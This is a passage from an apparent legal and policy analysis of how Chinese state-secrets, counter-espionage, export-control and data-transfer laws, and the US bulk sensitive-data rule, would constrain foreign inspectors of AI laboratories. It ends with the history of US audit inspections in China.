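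Most of these duties fall on "agencies and units", meaning state bodies and organisations involved with state secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* (2024) gives the same interpretation of the revision, but warns that multinational companies can encounter secrets when dealing with these organisations. A private laboratory that has never handled government secrets probably has none of its own, but it may acquire some if it joins a state research project or adapts a model for the police.

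### When nobody is sure

Under the Implementing Regulations, in force since September 2024, an organisation that thinks something may be secret but cannot find it on a list must protect it at a provisional level and report it within 10 working days. The national or provincial secrecy administration then has 10 working days to decide. If organisations disagree about something already classified, they must protect it at the highest level any of them claims until officials settle the dispute.

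Four weeks is a reasonable time to classify a document, but very slow if inspectors have already arrived. The procedure is also open only to agencies and units, so the director of a private laboratory that does no secret work may have no right to a ruling on her training code.

Officials may also decide whether material was secret, and at what level, after a disclosure. When they investigate a suspected leak, they ask the secrecy administration, which normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this by another 30.

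In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping his employer, an American consultancy, buy a database of Chinese oil wells. His defenders said that the database had been commercially available and that the authorities classified it only after the purchase.

A new provision in the 2024 law requires officials to guard against leaks from linking pieces of information that are harmless separately, and requires organisations to protect data that become secret when combined. An AI chip register is an obvious candidate for such protection. Even if one company's chip count may reveal little, a list of every large cluster in China would show a foreign military planner how much computing power the country has and where it is.

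### Work secrets

Article 64 of the revised law also covers "work secrets". These are matters an agency or unit produces or obtains in carrying out its functions that are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. The regulations require central state bodies to draw up lists of work secrets for their own fields. Staff responsible for a serious leak face disciplinary action.

Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept of work secrets has always applied mainly to government staff. That seems right, but work secrets could still affect an inspection. If the Chinese laboratory gave its safety tests to a regulator, the regulator's assessment could be a work secret even if the tests were not. The statute leaves the handling of work secrets to separate rules, so approval to show inspectors a state secret would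 not automatically cover that assessment.

### Showing a secret to a foreigner

If officials decide that part of the training code is secret, the laboratory may still be able to show it to the team. Under Article 37 of the law, other state rules govern such disclosures. Article 44 of the regulations requires the organisation to review and assess the disclosure, sign a confidentiality agreement and supervise compliance with it. The 2010 version of the law required approval from a central ministry or a provincial department. The new text doesn't name the approving authority, but a sensible director would still ask for written approval at that level.

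The laboratory also has to record everyone who learns highly secret or top secret information. The law bans mailing or shipping secret material abroad, and carrying it out of the country requires approval. Top secret material may not leave China unless the state has provided otherwise. Inspectors therefore need fewer permissions to read material at the laboratory than to take a copy of the model weights abroad.

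The penalties for skipping these steps are heavy. Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or "intelligence" to a foreign body normally carries five to ten years in prison. Minor cases carry less, and especially serious ones can carry a life sentence. Another article allows the death penalty where the harm is particularly grave. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that in May of that year a court sentenced a 78-year-old US citizen to life in prison for spying.

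Under a 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, a person who supplies foreigners with material that has no secrecy marking can still be guilty of supplying state secrets if she knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests. The court also defined "intelligence" as matters that bear on national security and interests and that are not public or should not be made public.

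### The Counter-Espionage Law

The Counter-Espionage Law covers unclassified information in much the same way, but in the statute itself. Article 4 defines espionage to include stealing, prying into, buying or illegally providing state secrets, intelligence, and other documents, data, materials and items that bear on national security and interests. A foreign organisation can commit this offence without any link to a spy agency, and so can a Chinese company that colludes with such an organisation. Espionage too minor to be a crime can still bring a fine and up to 15 days in detention.

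When the bill went to the legislature in 2022, its drafters said they were revising the old law partly because its concept of espionage was unclear. Many readers find the new version no clearer. Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) notes that some key terms are undefined. Japan's Foreign Ministry warns its citizens that the authorities may interpret the law in opaque and unpredictable ways, especially because Article 4 ends with "other espionage activities".

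China's Ministry of State Security rejects this criticism. It maintained in Global Times' *National security authorities refute speculations* (2023) that the law targets a very small number of criminal acts and does not make ordinary business data risky. The law's wording also gives inspectors a little support, because providing information is espionage only if done *illegally*, so a laboratory that hands over a file with proper approval should be safe. But the ban on prying has no such qualifier, and an inspector's follow-up questions could fall under it.

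### The consulting firms

In the spring of 2023, Chinese authorities investigated firms whose business is collecting information, which made foreign companies nervous. In March, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm that checks the backgrounds of companies and their owners, and detained five Chinese employees. In April, authorities questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain & Company. The revised Counter-Espionage Law did not take effect until July, so officials already had enough power to act under the old laws.

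In the Mintz case, the penalty that became public was a fine of about $1.5 million from Beijing's statistics bureau for conducting surveys without official approval, not for espionage. Mintz announced in March 2025 that the authorities had released all five detained employees, two years after the raid.

Capvision, a company with offices in Shanghai and New York, pays specialists to answer clients' questions about their industries. In May 2023, Chinese state television showed police searching its offices and accused it of helping foreign clients obtain secrets in sensitive fields. The broadcast said that a court had sentenced one specialist, a researcher at a state-owned company, to six years in prison. An AI inspector would also question specialists about sensitive technology and report the answers abroad. The Chinese government would have agreed to the inspector's questions, but that might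 not prevent a similar case if the security service had not been told.

Selling commercial goods can also lead to a case. In 2024, the Chinese-language *Global Times* reported that state security officers had investigated nearly 100 people and 11 companies over leaks of rice-breeding research. A former seed company manager had sold five varieties of parent seed to a company that a foreign intelligence agency had set up in China. According to the report, he knew that selling seeds abroad was illegal and wanted the deal kept quiet, so the case is weak evidence about openly authorised visits. But parent seeds resemble model weights in that a competitor who gets them can skip much of the research.

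An international inspector would probably have immunity from arrest, but the laboratory's staff would not. Nor would the Chinese employees of a private evaluator, who would be in much the same position as the five Mintz employees.

### Travel limits on AI staff

People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to leave China, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security. These employees receive secrecy training before a trip and must report on their activities abroad. After they leave the job, a cooling-off period limits where they may work and travel.

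The government now seems to be applying similar limits to AI staff at private companies, apparently without first classifying their work. In March 2025, officials fearing data leaks, technology theft and poaching advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report, says that by May 2026 some leading AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. Officials choose them by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also need approval, even for short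 trips.

These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The number of people the limits cover is unclear. But the accounts are consistent with each other, and the government has since published rules with similar aims.

The State Council's exit and entry regulations took effect on 15 September 2026. The commerce ministry and other departments may now bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if she has broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that could endanger industrial or technological security. The article that allows this ban sets no maximum length for it, although it limits two other bans to three years. The authorities must normally give written reasons, but may keep the ban secret from her if telling her could affect national security. According to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, officials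 said that people had left China improperly and then illegally transferred technology abroad.

The regulations apply only when there has been a violation, so they do not explain the approval system Bloomberg described, which covers people who have not been accused of wrongdoing. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would learn how Beijing uses the new powers only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

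Travel limits would make it hard for engineers at a laboratory in Hangzhou to answer questions at the inspectorate's headquarters or to join the inspectorate, though they would not stop foreigners from visiting the laboratory. The Chinese inspector on the team in the United States would need Beijing's permission to leave China, and the people who best understand frontier models are the ones Beijing most wants to keep at home. The regulations can also keep foreigners out, since immigration officials enforce entry bans on those on China's sanctions lists.

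### The five requests

Assume that the Chinese laboratory sells to the public and does a little work for the state, like its American counterpart.

| Request | Likely to be secret | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory and power records | Figures for military or security sites | Commercial figures, once someone combines them across many sites |
| Training code and logs | Code written for secret state projects | Unpublished methods that give China a lead |
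| Model weights | Versions trained for military or security bodies, or on secret data | Unreleased commercial models |
| Training data | Classified files from state bodies | Large collections that reveal something secret in combination |
| Test results | Government tests of weapons or hacking ability | The company's own tests on the same subjects |

Little of what inspectors want from a commercial laboratory is clearly secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Most of the remaining material is in the right-hand column. Data-export and technology-export rules may restrict that material even if it is not secret.

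The director has nearly as much reason to withhold the doubtful items as the secret ones. If she shows the inspectors the training code and officials later decide that it was intelligence, she could go to prison. If she refuses, the inspectors will complain to their headquarters, but nothing will happen to her unless Beijing has ordered her to cooperate. Refusing is therefore safer for her, even if she thinks the code is very probably unclassified.

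She also has a reason not to ask for a ruling. If the code is ruled secret, the engineers who work on it may need vetting and would need permission to travel. The regulations normally require Chinese nationality for staff who do secret work, so she might have to move any foreign engineers to other projects. A company that wants to hire internationally and sell abroad would rather leave the question open, which becomes a problem only when a foreign inspector asks to see the file.

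An American laboratory also has to guess whether some of its files are controlled, but its problem is milder. The US control list is public, whereas the Chinese director has to guess what is on a list she may not be allowed to read. A commercial company's own code also normally cannot be classified in the United States.

### Impossible, or up to Beijing?

These laws can be read as making inspection impossible. Article 13 of the secrets law and Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law both end in catch-all categories. Officials can decide whether material is protected after someone has shown it. The statutory test covers national "interests" as well as security, and in AI those interests could include staying ahead of the United States. A foreign government may also be unable to see the list that would show whether a particular refusal has a legal basis.

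The same open wording can also be read as leaving room for inspection, because officials' wide discretion to call something secret includes discretion not to. They can revise the lists as circumstances change, declassify material early, and approve disclosure to foreigners under Article 37. When an agency officially publishes something it had kept secret in the course of its work, the law treats it as declassified from that moment. The Communist Party leads all secrecy work, so a decision by its leaders to admit inspectors would bind the ministries whose approval the laboratory needs. China has hosted several hundred chemical weapons inspections, and it later admitted American audit inspectors after a long dispute.

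The second reading better describes what the Chinese state can do. Neither statute forbids an approved inspection, and China would probably find it easier to authorise one than the United States would to share Restricted Data, which Congress protects by statute. The first reading describes the position of a laboratory director who has no approval. A signed treaty would do little to change her position, because Article 37 refers her to state rules and not to treaties.

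Approval would have to come before the visit and describe the material broadly enough for inspectors to follow up on what they find. If it listed only certain files, the director would need new approval before answering an unexpected question about a log entry. Officials might prefer the narrow version because they could then control the inspection file by file without ever refusing it.

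## Rules on technology and data leaving China and the United States

Even if a Chinese laboratory's files are unclassified, its director has to check other laws before opening them to foreign inspectors. China has two separate sets of rules on technology exports and a third on data. The United States has had a rule on sensitive personal data since April 2025.

### Two Chinese regimes for technology

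The first regime covers dual-use items, meaning goods, technology and services with both civil and military uses. It is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and on regulations that took effect on 1 December 2024. Under Article 2 of the law, the controls apply when a controlled item leaves China and when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreign organisation or individual. The second condition does not mention a border, so it covers an engineer in Hangzhou who explains controlled technology to an American visitor, much as the US deemed-export rule would.

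The Chinese provision is less precise. It has no exemption for foreigners with permanent residence, no test for people with two passports, and no rule on whether letting someone look at a screen counts as "providing" what is on it.

The dual-use list does not appear to include general-purpose AI models or training code. But Article 12 requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities tell it, that the export could endanger national security and interests. This gives Beijing much the same power as an American is-informed letter. Beijing can also restrict exports to particular recipients. In June 2026 the commerce ministry put ten American companies on a control list under this law, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). An inspector employed by one of those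 companies could have trouble getting access to dual-use technology that other inspectors are allowed to see.

The second regime is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) explains. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and a set of regulations on technology trade, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) points out that neither belongs to the dual-use regime. The regulations cover transfers out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. It is not clear that a foreign inspector who reads a file in Hangzhou makes such a transfer, though taking notes home might count as one.

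One Chinese law clearly applies to a foreigner inside the building, but it does not list AI models. Another may soon list them, but it mainly covers transfers abroad. The American rules use one control list for both access by foreigners inside the country and transfers abroad. For now, an inspector may be able to read a Chinese laboratory's code on the premises without any technology licence, unless the authorities have invoked Article 12.

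The licensing procedure for restricted technology is also designed for sales. A company first applies for a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days, and may not begin substantive negotiations until it has one. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. An inspectorate has no contract to sign, and the two steps can take nine weeks in total, which is a long time to wait for a copy of code.

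### What the catalogue says about AI

China added content-recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's US business. Most of the AI entries in the July 2025 version, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), are still narrow. They restrict, for example, speech synthesis for Chinese and minority languages, automated exam marking, and some collections of Chinese text.

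Some older entries may matter more to inspectors. The catalogue restricts software, networking and parallel-processing technology for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations per second, a speed that a few modern AI chips together can exceed. Read literally, this could cover the training code that divides work among thousands of chips, though it is unclear whether officials read it that way. Other entries restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code, so some answers from a hacking test could need a licence before leaving China.

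On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six proposed AI prohibitions and 17 proposed restrictions. The most important restriction covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights
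- "global leading" capability

Core technology includes weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods for making training more efficient, which is most of what the inspectors asked for. BIS used the first test for its own control on weights, which it stopped enforcing in May 2025.

No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four released models had more than 2 trillion parameters. The third test is the hardest to predict, because a model can meet it by ranking in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including safety and training efficiency. The draft also does not specify whose ranking counts.

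The draft also classifies models by their training data. It would prohibit exporting models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and offered as a service. It would restrict exporting models trained on "important data", the next category down. A model could be exempt from that restriction if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data and the company met conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing the important data. An inspector would have to examine the training data to check that share, which is hard when the data is not allowed to leave the country.

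Several exclusions would help inspectors. The draft excludes weights and papers that are already public, as well as some services that let customers use a model without receiving it. The exclusion for services would probably allow remote queries. But installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry promises automatic licences for certain activities, but inspection isn't among those listed in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026): open-source release, Chinese-run computing abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research and work on international standards.

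Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal on 3 December. The previous revision took about six months from draft to adoption. Its consultation began on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

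The registration requirement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand, and also register exports they had already begun. Registration is not a licence. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in other cases that the ministry specifies. Giving inspectors a copy of the weights for testing doesn't fit any of the first three cases well. But the form asks about exports made without a contract, which suggests that the ministry wants registration to cover more than those three. A careful director would register the copy, or at least ask the ministry.

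### The Manus deal

China's review of Meta's purchase of Butterfly Effect shows how far the government may go to keep Americans from acquiring AI technology developed in China. Butterfly Effect makes Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding by itself. The company started in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and laid off most of its Beijing staff. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

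On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's acquisition of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI startup, complied with the laws on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. An analyst quoted in Bizcommunity's *Meta's Chinese AI acquisition investigated* thought a slow approval with conditions was more likely than a block. On 27 April China's state planning agency ordered the parties to reverse the deal. *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* (Liu, 2026) also cites a Financial Times report that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. Meta maintained that the purchase was lawful.

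Meta complied anyway, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, as Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta bought the company on 29 December, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

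The case began under the export laws, among others, but ChinaTalk attributes the reversal to a different power, a security review led by the planning agency. There seems to have been no public finding that Manus exported a restricted technology, so the case is weak evidence of what the catalogue covers. It is better evidence that Beijing can still control a company's technology after the company moves abroad, so inspectors could not count on examining a Chinese-developed model at a subsidiary in Singapore rather than in China. The new registration rule explicitly covers a change to foreign control, and ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence in future.

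Manus's executives had joined Meta, and Meta had connected the product to its internal systems within months. Manus can delete files, but no government can undo what Meta's engineers have learned. This gives Chinese officials a reason to be strict before an inspector visits.

### Data that may not leave China freely

Important data, in any quantity, may leave China only after a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The assessment normally takes up to 45 working days once the regulator accepts the application. The definition of important data is broad, but rules from March 2024 made it easier to apply. A company has to submit data for assessment as important data only if the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data are important, which gives it more certainty than it has under the secrets law.

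For personal information, the requirement depends mostly on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of that year. Stricter rules apply to operators of critical infrastructure. For other companies, the main thresholds are:

| People whose data leave China | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information, such as health records |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No special procedure | Standard contract or certification |
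| 10,000 to 100,000 | No special procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| More than 1 million | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Under the standard contract, the foreign recipient agrees to supervision by Chinese regulators. An international body would be very unlikely to sign it, because doing so would give the inspected state authority over its inspectors. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets China apply the terms of a treaty on sending personal information abroad instead. The Data Security Law seems to have no equivalent clause for important data.

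China's regulator treats remote access from abroad as an export of data. Its position is less clear when a foreigner reads the data in China. A 2017 draft standard would have counted it as an export to give data to a body inside the country that was not subject to Chinese jurisdiction, and an inspectorate with immunity fits that description. China did not adopt the draft, but it is a reason for the director to ask the regulator before letting the team open the files.

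### Requests from foreign authorities

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is a bigger obstacle. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information. Neither article sets a minimum quantity of data, and Article 36 covers every kind of data, so it could apply to a chip inventory as well as to medical records.

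It is debatable whether a treaty inspectorate is a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. In these articles, *foreign* most naturally means belonging to another state, and an international organisation belongs to no single state. The next article of the personal information law uses a wider phrase, "overseas organisations", which its drafters could have used here too. An inspectorate that only reports its findings also has no power to punish anyone.

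A Chinese official could reply that checking whether a company has obeyed a rule is law enforcement in substance. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the inspectorate would also pass information to Washington, where other agencies could use it to impose sanctions. If the purpose of Article 36 is to stop foreign governments from getting Chinese data without asking Beijing, an inspectorate could give them a way around it.

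The first reading fits the wording better, at least for the organisation's own staff. It is much weaker for an official on loan from BIS, because BIS investigates export violations and would still be her employer. Negotiators could reduce this problem by having the organisation employ its inspectors directly.

Both articles require the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests according to law and China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A treaty would therefore give the authorities a reason to approve a request, but a company would still need their approval before handing anything over. Neither article prevents the authorities from approving a whole category of requests in advance, though the articles don't specify which authority gives approval.

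A company that seriously breaches Article 36 can face a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business licence. The maximum fine under the personal information law is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department issued its rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, in January 2025, following an executive order of February 2024. The rule restricts deals that give certain foreigners access to large amounts of Americans' personal data. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the countries of concern as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

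The thresholds in the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025) depend on the type of data:

| Type of data | Number that must be exceeded |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other biological data of this kind, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
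| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

A company has to add up the data it has shared with the same recipient over 12 months. If inspectors took health records on 3,000 different people each quarter, the total would pass the threshold with the fourth sample. No minimum applies to precise locations at listed government sites or to data marketed as being about government staff.

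The data rule applies even to anonymised or encrypted data, whereas the EAR make an exception for properly encrypted files. The data rule excludes material that is lawfully and generally available to the public, including much of the text that companies collect from the web. It can still cover what a company derives from public material, such as face scans made from photographs.

The rule restricts dealings with "covered persons". These include companies based in or at least half owned by a country of concern, people who live mainly in such a country, and foreigners who work for its government or for a covered company. Citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Russian inspector who lives in Vienna and works for the international body is not covered unless the attorney general designates her individually, but a Chinese official on loan from Beijing is covered while she is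 outside the United States.

A Chinese inspector usually stops being a covered person once she lands in the United States. The Justice Department's data rule counts anyone in the country as a US person, so all six inspectors may normally read the data there. The deemed-export rule does almost the opposite, since it still treats a Chinese visitor to California as a foreigner. But in one of the data rule's examples, a data broker invites a Chinese resident to the United States to collect data and take them home. The Justice Department treats that as illegal evasion because the purpose of the trip was to avoid the ban. An inspection under a published agreement has a different purpose, but copying the data to a laptop bound for Beijing would look uncomfortably similar.

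The rule also excludes most inspections because it applies only to four kinds of arrangement: selling or licensing data, buying services, employment and investment. An American researcher may share genetic data with a Chinese co-author when no money or other benefit changes hands. Inspectors who pay the laboratory nothing and sell it nothing also seem to fall outside the rule. But hiring a private evaluator is a purchase of services, so if the evaluator is a Chinese company, the laboratory must follow federal security requirements and may not give it any bulk genetic data.

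The exemption for international agreements would probably cover inspections. Section 202.507 exempts transactions that are required or authorised by federal law or by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. It lists several agreements with China, on subjects such as customs, tax and scientific cooperation, but the list is not exhaustive. An AI agreement that expressly gave inspectors access to training data should qualify without any amendment to the rule. Such an agreement might not need the Senate's consent, since the 1979 science agreement on the list was not submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Another exemption covers transactions under a contract or other agreement with the US government, so officials could also protect a laboratory by signing an agreement with it about the visit.

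### Sampling the training data

Suppose each team wants to search its laboratory's training data and take a random sample of a million records. Some come from the public web and some from users' conversations, which include names, contact details and medical questions.

| Laboratory and inspectors | Reading on the premises | Taking a copy to Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| American, staff of the international body | Allowed | Probably allowed, and exempt if the agreement authorises it |
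| American, a Chinese evaluator that the laboratory hires | Security requirements above the thresholds, and no bulk genetic data | The same |
| Chinese, staff of the international body | Unclear for important data and personal information | Assessment for important data; for personal information, it depends on the numbers |
| Chinese, officials on loan from a foreign enforcement agency | Approval under Articles 36 and 41 | The same approval, as well as the export procedure |

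These answers cover only the data rules. The sample could still include another company's trade secrets or, in China, a collection of Chinese text that the technology catalogue restricts.

Smaller samples would be easier to send out of China. A sample with ordinary personal information on 90,000 people and no sensitive or important data needs no special procedure if the laboratory has sent nothing else abroad that year. But somebody has to find and remove sensitive material, such as medical questions, first. If the laboratory does that, it can also remove whatever it wants to hide, so the inspectors would want to watch, and they would have to read the unfiltered data to do so.

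A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so keeping the data on site doesn't entirely solve the problem. One of the American rule's examples is a chatbot that can repeat Americans' health records. A company can't legally license it to a covered person if the company knows, or should know, that customers can extract the records. The Chinese draft likewise restricts a model because of its training data, even if the data never leave the country. A laboratory that withheld a data set but supplied the model's weights might still have to show that nobody could recover the data from the weights.

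A program that searches the data inside the laboratory and reports only totals would avoid most of these rules. Inspectors could learn what share of the text was machine-written without seeing any person's records. Chinese law does not treat properly anonymised results as personal information, and a percentage contains no bulk data under the American rule. Article 36 could still apply if the total went to a foreign enforcement agency, because it covers any data stored in China.

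## How US audit inspectors gained access in China

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is an American enforcement body that inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities refused it access to files in China, partly on the ground that the files might contain state secrets. They have approved access since 2022.

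Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after frauds at Enron and other companies. It is a non-profit organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Any firm in the world that audits a US-listed company must register with the PCAOB and show it the audit work papers, which record what the auditors checked and what they found. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. Fortune (2022) reported that only mainland China and Hong Kong had failed to comply.

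### The 2009 rule

On 20 October 2009, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and the national secrecy and archives authorities issued a confidentiality rule for Chinese companies listing abroad. Under the rule, a foreign regulator needed Chinese approval to inspect a company or its auditor on site (Lee, 2022, *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*). Even with approval, Chinese officials had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulator had to rely on the results of a Chinese one.

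An audit file can contain secrets because auditors check what a company owns and whom it sells to. At a state oil company, the file could include unpublished figures for oil reserves or records of sales to the armed forces. Lee adds that the papers of large state-owned companies might indirectly reveal national plans.

The dispute was also about sovereignty, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2022), because the PCAOB wanted to inspect the firms in China itself, alone or jointly, while China wanted it to rely entirely on Chinese supervision. In December 2019 China wrote its position into Article 177 of the Securities Law. Foreign securities regulators may not investigate or collect evidence directly in China, and nobody may send them securities documents without official consent. But the article also lets the CSRC set up cooperation arrangements with foreign regulators, which later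 gave it a lawful way to admit the American inspectors.

### Longtop and the accounting firms

The conflict reached an American court in a case involving Longtop Financial Technologies, a software company in Xiamen with shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Its auditor, Deloitte's firm in Shanghai, resigned in May 2011, reporting that bank records did not match the company's books and that Longtop's chairman had admitted to fake revenue. The SEC demanded the audit work papers. Deloitte refused, arguing that its partners could go to prison under Chinese secrecy law if they handed the papers over directly. That September the SEC asked a federal court in Washington to enforce its demand.

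In December 2012 the SEC also brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five accounting networks, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), for withholding papers on nine companies the SEC suspected of fraud. Sassi, Hung and Leung (2022), in *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement on inspection*, trace the long deadlock to this case. In January 2014 an SEC judge barred the four largest affiliates from auditing US-listed companies for six months. He had little sympathy for their dilemma because they had built this business knowing they might be unable to obey the SEC.

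The firms appealed, so the ban never took effect, and in February 2015 each paid $500,000 to settle. By then the CSRC had begun passing papers to the SEC, including many on Longtop, and the SEC had dropped its court case over the Longtop papers.

The accountants were in much the same position as the director of the Chinese AI laboratory in the hypothetical inspection. The SEC could punish the firms, but the firms could not change Chinese law. A ban would also have disrupted the audits of American multinationals, which used the same firms to check their Chinese subsidiaries.

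### The limited deal of 2013

The PCAOB signed a memorandum with the CSRC and China's finance ministry in May 2013. According to Han Kun, China agreed to give the American regulators audit papers that contained no state secrets. The memorandum covered enforcement, where a regulator has a particular case to investigate. It did not give the PCAOB a right to routine inspections, which it uses to find problems that nobody has yet reported.

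The two sides also tried to build trust. In October 2012, a PCAOB delegation watched the CSRC inspect a Big Four firm. In 2016, the two sides agreed on a pilot inspection of one mainland firm, but Lee reports that the PCAOB could not finish it because the Chinese authorities withheld some papers and redacted others. The CSRC described the same pilot as evidence of its cooperation. It said it had helped with the inspection in 2017 and had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019 (Xinhua, 2020).

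### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $300 million of sales. The following month the US Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December. The Act requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if, for three years in a row, a foreign authority's position has kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor.

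This meant that refusing inspections would hurt Chinese companies, and so also a government that wanted them to raise money abroad. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, so trading bans could begin in 2024. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* put the number of companies at risk at roughly 200, with a combined value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

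Delisting would have hurt Americans too. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that US institutions held $200 billion of these shares. But the SEC could not legally spare the companies once the three years were up, which made the threat more believable. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) concludes that the Act probably prompted China to agree. The timing fits, since the SEC began naming companies in March 2022 and the CSRC began helping with new PCAOB document requests in April.

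China could also limit what inspectors saw by withdrawing sensitive companies from US exchanges. In May 2022 YJ Fischer, the SEC's head of international affairs, publicly suggested that it do this with companies it considered too sensitive to comply, as Johnson reported for Reuters. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced in August that they would leave the New York exchange, and the regulators signed a deal two weeks later.

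### What the two sides agreed

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed the Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. They have not published it, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders know its terms only from statements by each side. The Congressional Research Service compared these statements and found that they differ.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
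| Choice of firms and files | The PCAOB chooses alone, without consulting Chinese officials | The two sides discuss inspection plans in advance |
| Access to work papers | Inspectors see everything, with no redactions | The CSRC obtains the papers and passes them on |
| Personal and other restricted data | Inspectors view the data under a "view only" procedure, but may keep what they need | Special handling applies, as Chinese data law requires |
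| Interviews | Inspectors question anyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Later use | The PCAOB may pass information to the SEC for any SEC purpose | Chinese law governs transfers, and both sides agree how to protect sensitive data |

Most of these differences can be reconciled. The PCAOB can choose a file on its own and then tell the CSRC, which needs to know which papers to fetch. A Chinese official can sit in the room while a US inspector asks the questions, although the witness may then speak less freely.

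The terms on restricted data are harder to reconcile. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* cites the SEC's assurance that nobody may withhold or redact audit information "for any reason". Inspectors were to see restricted data, such as names and identity numbers, only in a private viewing. Yet according to the American account, they could also keep such data to support their findings. "View only" therefore seems to be the usual rule, with an exception for evidence. The unpublished text may specify who decides when the exception applies.

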